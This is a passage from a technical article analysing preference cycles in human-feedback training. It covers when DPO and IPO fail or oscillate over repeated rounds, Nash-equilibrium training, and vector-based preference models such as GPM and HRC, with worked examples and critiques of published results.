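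The theorem also concerns the panel of raters, not the population they come from. In the weighted version, the population's preference probability for y over y′ is λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), which is Bradley–Terry with reward log λ, so the population has no majority cycle. Cycles arise because a few raters represent the population imperfectly. For a fixed set of responses whose weights all differ, adding raters makes the cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences. Their result supports this for the majority preferences of a small panel, but not for the population in their own model.

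Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues also estimate by simulation that about 6 per cent of the possible mixtures of these rankings give cyclic majorities. The simulation weights every mixture equally, so this is not an estimate of how often real groups of raters have cyclic preferences.

### Testing a dataset for cycles

A test for cycles needs several independent votes on each pair in a triple, with each response shown first equally often. Researchers can show that a majority cycle is real only if all three majorities are larger than chance would explain. Detecting one 60 per cent majority at the 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of success, takes about 150 votes. A whole triple therefore takes at least 450 votes, and more if researchers correct for testing many triples. If the same people judge the same pairs twice, researchers can separate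 disagreement between raters from each rater's own inconsistency.

With fewer votes, researchers can still compare the total number of cycles with what noise would produce. They can count the cycles in votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, as Xing did for the circulating part of the Chatbot Arena votes. With one vote per pair, the expected number can also be calculated directly. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions around a triple are equally likely, so its chance of being cyclic is

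2 · p(A ≻ B) · p(B ≻ C) · p(C ≻ A).

If repeated votes on the same three responses produce cycles in one direction far more often than in the other, noise around a single reward does not explain the difference.

The rate of cycles caused by noise depends on how far apart the responses are in reward. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that when n items have equally spaced Bradley–Terry rewards, the expected number of cyclic triples grows only in proportion to n, because nearly all of them involve close neighbours. The total number of triples grows as n³, so the cyclic share falls as 1/n². A cycle rate of 1 per cent could therefore be high for a hundred well-separated responses, while 20 per cent is normal for three similar ones.

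The same paper measures consistency with a coefficient ζ, which is one minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. In a complete set of comparisons among 80 responses, *JEV versus LLMs* found 639 cyclic triples out of 82,160, or 0.8 per cent. The largest possible number is 21,320, so ζ is 0.97.

A cycle rate above what Bradley–Terry noise would produce doesn't prove that majorities are cyclic, because transitive preferences that are not additive can also produce extra cycles by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset, after controlling for the prompt, the order of the options and their labels. These violations rule out Bradley–Terry noise around a single scale, but they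 don't give a cycle rate, since preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still have an order. The paper does include one genuine cycle, in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was asked whom to sacrifice and chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

### How much this matters for DPO and IPO

In many standard datasets, the label format rules out cycles within a prompt, so DPO and IPO never train on them. Cycles can occur when a judge compares several responses to the same prompt in pairs. For most language-model judges, the measured rates in this setting are between 1 and 15 per cent, and an unknown part of that is due to noise.

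Most of these cycles probably do little harm, because they tend to occur among similar responses with nearly even preferences. If three majorities of 55 per cent form a cycle and the pairs are equally common, DPO's best average loss is 0.693, against 0.688 for a model free to fit each pair separately. The policy stays at π_ref, as in the earlier symmetric cycle, and a slight majority of raters prefers one of the other two responses to whichever one it produces.

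Non-additive preferences seem to be a more common problem than cycles. JEV's preferences were transitive in 98.4 per cent of 11,841 triples but satisfied strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.2 per cent. These figures come from one model on one kind of task. Where strong stochastic transitivity fails, changing which responses are compared can change which response DPO and IPO rank first, even without a cycle. Developers would learn more about whether the methods suit their data by varying the sampling distribution than by counting cycles.

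Prompts about contested values could be an exception. Raters disagree about them in structured ways, the majorities can be large, and more votes would not remove a cycle. The low average cycle rates for language-model judges are weak evidence that cycles are rare on these prompts, because a judge's cycles come from its own inconsistency, not from disagreement among people.

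## Repeated training rounds on fresh comparisons

The comparisons discussed so far came from a fixed distribution μ. Many developers instead train in rounds, each time sampling responses from the current policy, collecting new labels and training on them. Some also update the reference policy. Under IPO, a response's reward is its average win rate against μ. If μ is the current policy, this reward changes whenever the policy does, and cyclic preferences can keep the policy changing indefinitely.

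### A reward that moves with the policy

Chen and colleagues model the rounds with two parameters between 0 and 1. The first, λ, is the share of responses that come from the current policy π_t, with the rest coming from a fixed distribution π_0, so that

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0.

The second, α, sets how far the reference follows the policy. The reference for round t is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so it never moves if α = 0 and always equals the latest policy if α = 1. Each round has unlimited labels and trains IPO to its exact optimum. With β converted to the KL weight used here, which is the inverse of theirs, the next policy satisfies

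log π_{t+1}(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ_t)/β + constant.

In the symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a. A's average win rate is ½ + a[μ(B) − μ(C)]. If μ is uniform, the averages are equal and, as before, a single round leaves the policy at the reference. But if μ puts the most weight on A, C has the highest average because it beats A.

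Suppose a = 0.4, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0, and the policy starts by giving A almost every time. After one round it gives C with probability 0.98. After the next it gives B with about the same probability, then A again, and so on without end. The implicit reward in each round is necessarily a scalar potential, but it changes from round to round. Repeated rounds on the policy's own responses keep the policy moving among the three responses, whereas a single round on uniform comparisons discards the preference cycle.

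### When the uniform policy becomes unstable

If π_ref and π_0 are both uniform, the uniform policy is a fixed point, meaning that a policy exactly there stays there. To see whether a policy close to it returns, write δ(A) for π_t(A) − ⅓, and likewise for B and C. For small deviations, log π_t(A) exceeds its value at the uniform policy by about 3δ(A), and A's average win rate is ½ + aλ[δ(B) − δ(C)]. Near the uniform policy, a small change in a response's logit changes its probability by a third as much, provided the changes in the three logits sum to zero, as they do here. The new deviation is therefore

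δ′(A) = αδ(A) + (aλ/3β)[δ(B) − δ(C)],

with matching equations for B and C.

The first term pulls the policy straight back towards the uniform point if α is below one. The second pushes it sideways, because the products δ(A)[δ(B) − δ(C)], δ(B)[δ(C) − δ(A)] and δ(C)[δ(A) − δ(B)] sum to zero. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two terms add up. Since the deviations sum to zero, the squares of their three differences total three times the squares of the deviations themselves. Each round therefore multiplies the sum of squared deviations by

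α² + a²λ²/(3β²).

If this factor is greater than one, the uniform point is unstable and the policy spirals away from it. Chen and colleagues derive this condition in Proposition 12 from the eigenvalues of the same linear approximation. A larger majority, more sampling from the current policy, a smaller β and a reference that follows the policy more closely all make instability more likely.

Their Theorem 13 gives a condition under which the rounds converge from any starting policy, for any preference matrix. The table compares the two conditions for a = 0.4 and λ = 1.

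| α | Uniform point unstable if | Theorem 13 guarantees convergence if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | β < 0.23 | β > 0.35 |
| 0.5 | β < 0.27 | β > 0.69 |
| 0.9 | β < 0.53 | β > 3.46 |
| 1 | always | never |

The conditions leave a gap because the theorem covers the worst case. Its proof allows for the probabilities changing by up to half as much as the logits, but at the uniform point the factor is one third. At α = 0, using one third would lower the β needed for the guarantee to 0.23 and close the gap. For larger α, the proof also adds the pull towards the fixed point and the sideways push as if they acted in the same direction. Training can still converge inside the gap. For example, at α = 0 and β = 0.25, a policy that starts by giving A almost every time spirals in to the uniform policy.

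Theorem 13 requires α + λN/(2β) to be below one, where N is the spectral norm of the matrix of p − ½, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. N measures how strong the preferences are, whether or not they form a cycle, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as the component of the preferences that can cause cycling. For example, N is √3·a both for the symmetric cycle and for transitive preferences in which A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with probability ½ + a.

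For three responses, the linear approximation shows what does matter. Near any fixed point, the squared deviations change in the long run by a factor per round of

α² + λ²L² π(A)π(B)π(C)/β²,

where L is the total of p − ½ around the loop and the probabilities are those at the fixed point. With equal pair weights, L is three times the circulating part on each edge. So the part of the preferences that IPO cannot fit in a single round is exactly the part that makes the policy rotate over many.

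### Simulations on constructed cycles

Chen and colleagues simulated the rounds on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model responses with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five criteria at random and set the preference probability to σ of the difference between their scores on it. They kept only the 118 matrices with a majority cycle and the 4,924 with strong stochastic transitivity.

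The simulation ran for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy. It updates four probabilities by formula and does not train a language model. The cycles come from switching criteria between pairs, so the share of matrices that were cyclic, 1.6 per cent, does not estimate how often raters' preferences cycle.

Across the 118 cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillations grew with α and with λ/β. At the more extreme settings, the size varied a lot between matrices, as one would expect if each matrix has its own threshold. Further tests on one cyclic and one transitive matrix used the results of five simulated votes per pair instead of the exact probabilities. Oscillation and convergence were still visible, although the timing and size of the swings differed between sets of votes.

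They also show one cyclic matrix in detail, with λ = 0.5. The policy converged at α = 0.45 and β = 1.25, and they report lasting oscillations after either lowering β to 0.0625 or raising α to 0.9. The linear approximation supports the first result but not the second. At α = 0.9 and β = 1.25, deviations from the fixed point of the printed matrix shrink by roughly 10 per cent a round, so an oscillation should be clearly visible for a few dozen rounds and then fade. Either the plotted oscillation was fading, or the settings used differed from the printed ones.

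### Collapse when preferences are transitive

If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the top response has the highest average win rate against any μ. Repeated rounds then push the policy in the same direction every time. At a fixed point, the equation for the rounds becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/[β(1 − α)]) / Z.

This is IPO's usual optimum with β(1 − α) in place of β. If the reference moves 90 per cent of the way to the latest policy (α = 0.9), the KL penalty is therefore ten times weaker in the long run.

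This example uses the transitive matrix with 0.60 for every pair, a uniform μ that never changes, a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1. With a fixed reference, A's probability is 0.56. With α = 0.9, it rises to 0.999, even though no comparison comes from the trained policy. With α = 1, nothing pulls the policy back towards π_ref, and the policy approaches one that always gives A. Chen and colleagues prove this convergence for strongly transitive preferences in which responses next to each other in the ranking have different win probabilities against at least one opponent. They call the loss of variety entropy collapse.

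For α below one, their Theorem 14 gives a lower bound on the top response's eventual probability that does not depend on π_ref. They conclude that repeated rounds dilute the influence of the reference, so a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration. But the fixed-point equation contains π_ref with its full weight, and the bound can fail if π_ref strongly favours a response that most raters reject. Suppose there are two responses, 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, β = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and α = 0. The average win rates of A and B differ by 0.1 for every μ, so training raises A's log-odds by 10. If A's log-odds under the reference are −20, they end at −10, and A's probability is below 0.0001 instead of at least 0.60, as the theorem requires.

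The proof drops the reference's log-ratios in its last step, which is justified only if the reference already ranks the responses in the right order. A log-ratio of −20 is plausible, since the reference log-ratios that Yang and colleagues measured varied widely.

The effect of sampling from the current policy is less clear than that of moving the reference. Chen and colleagues list a larger λ among the causes of collapse, but in their simulations on transitive matrices it slightly increased the variety of the final policy. Both effects are possible because changing the opponents can widen one response's lead over another while narrowing its lead over a third. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry rewards of 4, 2 and 0. If the opponents change from uniform to all A, A's lead over B in average win rate widens from 0.288 to 0.381, but its lead over C narrows from 0.575 to 0.482.

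### Repeated rounds of DPO

If Bradley–Terry holds, DPO fits the same rewards for every μ, so with a fixed reference, a second exact round reproduces the policy from the first. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, it adds the same amount to the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities, namely their reward gap divided by β. Ten rounds then produce the same policy as a single round with a tenth of the β.

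In the symmetric cycle, DPO's rewards do depend on μ. For nearly even predictions they are about four times IPO's, so the sideways push is four times as large. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues derive the matching condition, which in the notation used here is

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1.

With a = 0.4 and λ = 1, the uniform point is unstable when β is below about 0.92 for α = 0, and below about 2.12 for α = 0.9. DPO's usual β of 0.1 is well below both thresholds.

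Their convergence guarantee for DPO is too conservative to be useful in practice. With three responses, a uniform π_0, λ = 0.5 and a fixed reference, it requires β above 72, but the uniform point of the same cycle is unstable only when β is below 0.46. In the DPO simulations on cyclic matrices, the oscillations grew as λ rose or β fell, as they did for IPO, but hardly changed with α. On transitive matrices, the policy again became concentrated, mainly as β fell.

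### The preference game

A policy that no longer changes when trained against itself has a natural interpretation in game theory. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response to the opponent's, minus β times its own policy's KL divergence from π_ref, plus β times the opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

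If the opponent plays μ, the best reply is IPO's optimum for that μ, since the opponent's KL term is beyond the player's control. A policy that is its own best reply therefore satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β) / Z,

with π on both sides. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this is the stationary point of online IPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and takes gradient steps on the IPO loss. The gradient treats the sampled responses as given and ignores the policy's influence on which responses appear. They also show that the average step points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy takes a gradient step to improve its payoff against a copy of itself.

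The game has only one such policy, even when preferences form a cycle. Suppose π and π′ both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

β[log π(y) − log π′(y)] = p(y ≻ π) − p(y ≻ π′) + constant.

Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and summing over y removes the constant, because both policies sum to one. The preference terms also cancel, because p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add to one. The left side becomes β times the sum of the two KL divergences between π and π′, so both divergences are zero and the policies are the same.

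The equilibrium can mix several responses because each response in a cycle loses to another, as A does to C. In the uneven cycle, where 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C two thirds. Every response wins half the time against this mixture, so neither player can gain by changing policy. The table compares equilibria for a uniform reference with the result of one round on uniform comparisons.

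| Training | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.484 |
| Equilibrium, no KL penalty | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

A leads after one round because it beats B so heavily. Beating B matters less in the game, because a good opponent rarely chooses B. Repeated full rounds with λ = 1 and α = 0 reach the middle row slowly. A's probability rises and falls along the way, with peaks of 0.665 in the first round, 0.532 in the fifth and 0.482 in the ninth, before settling at 0.387.

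The equilibrium can also correct a transitive ranking that one round gets wrong. In the earlier example, 58 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 58 per cent prefer A to C, and 92 per cent prefer B to C. One round on uniform comparisons makes B more likely than A, but at the equilibrium for β = 0.1, A has a probability of about 0.59 and B about 0.35. As the policy improves, it rarely samples C, so B gains little from being preferred to C. Sampling from the current policy can therefore improve IPO's ranking, although it can also destabilise training.

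Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty or exact ties, the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by majority. The mix must include at least three responses, because with only two, a majority would prefer one and a player would gain by always giving it. In their model of randomly ranked responses, the chance that a panel of three raters has a majority winner among n responses falls roughly as 1/√n. They take this as evidence that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But if 51 per cent of raters prefer A to every alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives A, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer.

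### Why the latest policy can keep circling

The equilibrium is a fixed point, but training need not reach it. In the symmetric cycle with α = 1, nothing pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference, and the sideways push moves it around the uniform point. The policy would stay on a closed orbit if the steps were infinitely small, but with finite steps the squared deviation grows by a factor of 1 + a²λ²/(3β²) each round, and the policy spirals outward.

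The average policy over many rounds can still approach the equilibrium. In the earlier example, where the policy gave A, C and B in turn, the average over three rounds was almost uniform. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that classical results on self-play mostly concern this average, not the latest policy. A guarantee about the average doesn't help a developer who deploys only the latest model. The developer could deploy the average by keeping every round's model and choosing one at random for each response, but this means storing many large models.

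Smaller steps also help when the game has a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller α for stability, which is right if β stays the same. But changing α alone also changes the fixed point, whose penalty is β(1 − α). For the symmetric cycle with a = 0.4 and λ = 1, compare two settings that both have a long-run penalty of 0.1:

- With α = 0 and β = 0.1, each round multiplies the squared deviation by 5.33, so the uniform point is unstable.
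- With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the factor is 0.86, so nearby policies converge.

The second setting keeps each new policy close to the last one while still pulling it weakly towards π_ref. Updating the reference to follow the policy can therefore stabilise training, provided that β increases to compensate.

Several self-play methods for language models use related updates. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes SPPO, which estimates each response's chance of beating the current policy and trains the next policy on that estimate with a squared loss. SPPO uses the previous policy as its reference, which corresponds to α = 1 and λ = 1. SPO, another method from 2024, also rewards a response for how often it beats other samples from the current policy. INPO uses online mirror descent to find the equilibrium, adding a multiple of each response's payoff to its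 log-probability at every step. ONPO uses an optimistic version, which predicts the next payoff from earlier ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds DSPPO, which uses a preference model that separates the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences.

The extragradient method, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies to Nash learning, can turn an outward spiral into an inward one by anticipating the opponent's next move. It takes a trial step, computes the payoffs there, and uses them to update the original policy. The size of the sideways push relative to the deviation is ε = aλ/(√3β). With α = 1, an ordinary round multiplies the squared deviation by 1 + ε², while an extragradient round multiplies it by 1 − ε² + ε⁴, which is below one if ε is below one. For a = 0.4, λ = 1 and β = 1, the factors are 1.053 and 0.950.

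*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a procedure, A2L, that turns the average policy of one learning algorithm into the latest policy of another, for a large family of games. One resulting algorithm approaches equilibrium at a rate of log d/T, where d is the number of possible actions and T the number of rounds. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log d is about 1,080, so ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative only after thousands of rounds. It also assumes that each player receives the exact payoff gradient, whereas raters provide only noisy comparisons of a few responses.

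*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies self-play policy gradient, which it identifies with online IPO, for parametrized policies rather than policies that can set each response's probability freely. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, but the analysis also points to a possible stability problem. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which uses the self-play updates within a proximal point method. This method solves a series of easier games, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Cyclic preferences therefore need not cause lasting oscillation, and whether they do depends on the step size, penalty strength and update rule.

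### Online training of a language model

Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on summarising news articles, using a 770-million-parameter policy. A separate 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled the fresh pairs, so the policy learned from that model's predictions rather than new human judgements. They then used Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries from the trained policies.

They also tested IPO-MD, which draws both responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference, proportional to π^(1−m) π_ref^m for a mixing weight m. Near the uniform point of the symmetric cycle, this blend reduces the sideways push just as setting λ to 1 − m does. At IPO-MD's fixed point, the blend is the equilibrium of a game with the larger penalty β/(1 − m), and the trained policy is the best reply to the blend. Sampling whole responses from the blend is infeasible, so they mixed the two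 models' logits one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from the blend.

The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred online IPO's summaries to those from each of the other methods. Nash-MD-PG is Munos and colleagues' algorithm, SLiC replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, and RL is policy-gradient training on a reward model. All of them trained on freshly sampled responses.

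| Opponent | Online IPO preferred |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% |
| Online DPO | 60.8% |
| SLiC | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% |
| RL | 79.1% |

The gap between online IPO and IPO-MD was within the variation between training runs. Calandriello and colleagues infer that these two methods are closer to a Nash optimum than the others. Beating five particular opponents is weak evidence for that, since an equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every possible opponent. The judge was a different model from the one that supplied the training preferences, and the two models' preferences may have different equilibria. The average preferences among the six methods contain no cycle, so the comparison doesn't show how online IPO performs when preferences are cyclic.

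Online DPO generally has a different stationary point from online IPO, because DPO fits larger reward gaps to the same majorities. Calandriello and colleagues prove that for two responses, the stationary points coincide only when raters are evenly split. The difference in scale also appeared in their experiment, where the two methods performed similarly against the RL baseline for small β, but online IPO's performance fell much faster as β grew.

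## Preference models that can represent cycles

A policy gives each response one log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the differences between these log-ratios sum to zero around any loop of responses, so no training method can make a policy represent a preference cycle. Only a model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one raters prefer can represent one.

A preference model that can represent cycles matters most in repeated training, where the model often replaces the raters. In the uneven cycle, with majorities of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair ranks A first. If its probabilities define the preference game and there is no KL penalty, the best policy always gives A, although most raters prefer C to A. A model that reproduces the raters' actual probabilities leads instead to the equilibrium mixture, which gives C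 two thirds of the time. The preference model represents the cycle, and the policy learns different probabilities because its target has changed.

### Scoring pairs with vectors

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, y has two coordinates (a, b) and y′ has (a′, b′). The log-odds of preferring y to y′ are

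s(y, y′) = b·a′ − a·b′.

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities for the two orders therefore add up to one, and a response compared with itself has a probability of one half. If every response has a = 1 and b equal to its reward, the score is r(y) − r(y′), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

If instead the coordinates form a vector of length one at an angle θ, the score is sin(θ − θ′). Put rock at 0°, paper at 120° and scissors at 240°:

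| Pair | Difference in angle | Score | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper over rock | 120° | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| Scissors over paper | 120° | 0.866 | 0.70 |
| Rock over scissors | −240° | 0.866 | 0.70 |

The scores add up to 2.60 around the loop, whereas differences between rewards would add up to zero. The model computes a positive factor g from the prompt and multiplies each score by it, which makes the majorities larger or smaller. A factor of 0.80 gives the two-thirds majorities of the three-rater cycle.

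The same formula can also represent preferences that are transitive but not additive. With A at 120°, B at 60° and C at 0°, all three scores are again 0.866, but now A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. With g = 0.47, each of these probabilities is 0.60, which gives the transitive matrix that Bradley–Terry could not fit. A GPM can therefore fit data better than Bradley–Terry even when the data contain no cycle.

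Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of coordinates, each with its own factor, and the model adds their scores. The paper proves that vectors with 2n coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds for n responses. In the proof, half of each vector identifies the response and the other half stores its row of the table, divided by two. The score for y against y′ is then half of their entry from the row for y, plus half of the same entry recovered from the row for y′. This shows that suitable vectors exist for a known table, but not that a network can compute them from the text of new responses.

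The main experiments use vectors of two to eight coordinates, scaled to length one to keep training stable. With two coordinates, this scaling limits which cycles the model can represent. If two majorities in a three-way cycle have equal log-odds, the third majority's log-odds must be less than twice as large. In the uneven cycle they are 5.4 times as large, so the scaled model can't match them. Four coordinates are enough, because the second pair can make up the differences in length.

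Statisticians had used related models before. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a 2005 version of Bradley–Terry by Causeur and Husson that represents each object as a point on a plane. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a general framework in which the table of probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per object nearly determine it.

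### Models that read both responses together

A more direct way to represent cycles is to train a network to predict the winner from the prompt and both responses together. Such a network can compare details of the two responses, while a GPM computes each response's vector without access to the other response, so the vector has to contain everything relevant. But comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, against K runs for a GPM.

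| Model | Runs for 5 responses | Runs for 100 responses | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 5 | 100 | no |
| GPM | 5 | 100 | yes |
| Reads both responses | 10 | 4,950 | yes |

A GPM must still calculate a score for every pair, but this takes only a few multiplications.

When a model reads both responses together, their order also affects its prediction. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that shuffling the order in the training data reduces this effect but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Averaging the log-odds from both orders removes the asymmetry but requires running the model twice as many times.

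### The test on constructed cycles

To test whether a GPM can learn cycles, the researchers trained a GPM and a Bradley–Terry model on each of the four datasets they had built from UltraFeedback by switching the rating criterion between pairs. Both models started from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google. The GPM predicted 100 per cent of preferences correctly on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent correctly.

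A scalar reward can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, which limits its accuracy to 66.7 per cent. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that limit, although the abstract compares them to random guessing.

The GPM's perfect score shows that it can store cycles, as the theorem already implied. The score is weak evidence that a GPM would find cycles in new data. Each dataset has only a few hundred instances, training went through them 50 times, and the reported accuracy is for the training dataset, although the paper says the comparison pairs were different from those used in training.

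### Adding a scalar reward to the vectors

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a GPM entangles two things, an overall ranking and the cycles within it. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each response both a scalar reward and a vector:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + vector score of y against y′.

A GPM with two coordinates can't represent a fourth response, D, that beats rock, paper and scissors. The vectors for those three sum to zero, so D's scores against them also sum to zero and can't all be positive. Four coordinates are enough, because the three responses can form their cycle in the first pair of coordinates and share one direction in the second pair, where D points at a right angle to them.

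The paper also claims that, for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle that the model can't represent together with a response D that beats every member of the cycle. The proof uses a cycle whose members have the same position in every pair of coordinates. This example doesn't prove the claim, because one pair can produce the same scores with a larger factor, which leaves the other pairs free to represent D.

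A different example does show a limitation, if the model has to match the scores exactly. Suppose five responses are spaced at equal angles around a circle, and the score between two of them is sin Δ + ½ sin 2Δ, where Δ is the difference in angle. Matching these scores uses all four coordinates and forces the five vectors to sum to zero, so no D can beat all five. If the model only has to predict which response the majority prefers, sin Δ alone gives the same winners and leaves the other two coordinates free to represent a D that beats all five. The limitation may therefore matter little in practice.

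HRC avoids the problem because D can have a scalar reward large enough to outweigh any vector score. In principle, a GPM with two more coordinates than HRC's vectors could do the same. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes HRC as a constrained GPM in which the scalar acts as a shortcut, so HRC's advantage would be that it learns rankings more easily.

A test of this used UltraFeedback triples that form a cycle, each with a fourth response that beats all three. Accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 per cent as the models learned which response was best, then towards 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a GPM with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy, while a GPM with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle. A scalar reward can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83 per cent.

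### When the vector term is purely cyclic

HRC separates ranking from cycles only if the vectors average to zero. Each response's average vector score against the others is then also zero, so the vector term adds nothing to the ranking. This zero average score for each response is the condition for a circulating part in the decomposition of Jiang and colleagues, applied to log-odds.

The trained model did not meet this condition. For HRC with two-coordinate vectors on Gemma-2B-it, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. If all the vectors were identical, the length would be 1. The paper concedes that the vector term may capture some of the ranking.

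A simple correction fixes this without retraining. Let m be the average vector for the responses to a prompt. Subtracting m from every vector makes the vector term purely cyclic. For each pair of responses, this removes the difference between their vector scores against m. Adding each response's score against m to its scalar reward then leaves every prediction unchanged. Without this correction, the size of the vector term does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

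### Training a policy with these models

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains policies with General Preference Optimization (GPO). In each round, GPO samples several responses from the current policy, averages each response's log-odds of beating the others, and raises the probabilities of those with high averages. It thus optimises the log-odds version of ΨPO with a new μ in every round. The self-play method SPPO averages the preference probabilities instead. Both methods reduce the preferences to one number per response before they update the policy.

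*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* modifies SPPO to create Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which changes the weights of HRC's two terms from round to round. In round t, the score is

(1 + c/√t) · [r(y) − r(y′)] + (1 − c/√t) · vector score.

The main experiments use c = 1, which gives the vector term no weight in the first round and more weight later, so that the policy can learn the overall ranking before the finer, cyclic preferences. The paper proves that the average policy over T rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The experiments ran for three rounds and evaluated the policy from each round, not the average.

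The first table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. All the preference models used the same training data.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, 2 coordinates and a scalar | 57.63% | 70.95% |
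| HRC, 4 coordinates and a scalar | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The second table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy performed after three rounds with each preference model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an early version of GPT-4 on difficult prompts. "2B" and "8B" give the size of the preference model.

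| Training | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13% | 33.13% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

With the smaller preference model, HRC and DSPPO together improve on Bradley–Terry by about five points on AlpacaEval and six on Arena-Hard. With the larger one, the improvement is about one point.

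### Do the gains come from cycles?

Representing cycles can't directly raise a model's score on these benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a scalar reward of one for every correct response and zero for every incorrect one would get a perfect score. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the win rate against a fixed opponent, and the policy that maximises it gives the response with the highest average win rate. Representing cycles could still help indirectly, by improving what the model learns from its training data, but showing this would require a controlled comparison.

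The published ablations don't show whether any gain from the vector term comes from representing cycles or from added capacity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* removed the prompt-dependent factor, the limit on the scalar reward and the scaling of vectors to length one, each separately, but never the vector term alone. The Bradley–Terry baseline lacks the vector term, but it also lacks the extra outputs and the prompt-dependent factor. A fair control would replace the vector score with a second scalar difference that has its own prompt-dependent factor, so that the model had similar capacity but could not represent a cycle. Neither this paper nor *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports such a control.

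The differences between models are also small compared with the effects of design details. On Llama, the best RewardBench 2 score in the ablations is 71.25 per cent, from a version of HRC without unit-length vectors, which beats every complete version. The paper gives no range across training runs. It highlights HRC's results on the "Ties" part of the benchmark, where several answers are equally correct. On Llama, HRC scored 74.51 per cent there and Bradley–Terry 73.53 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 102 items, so the difference is one item.

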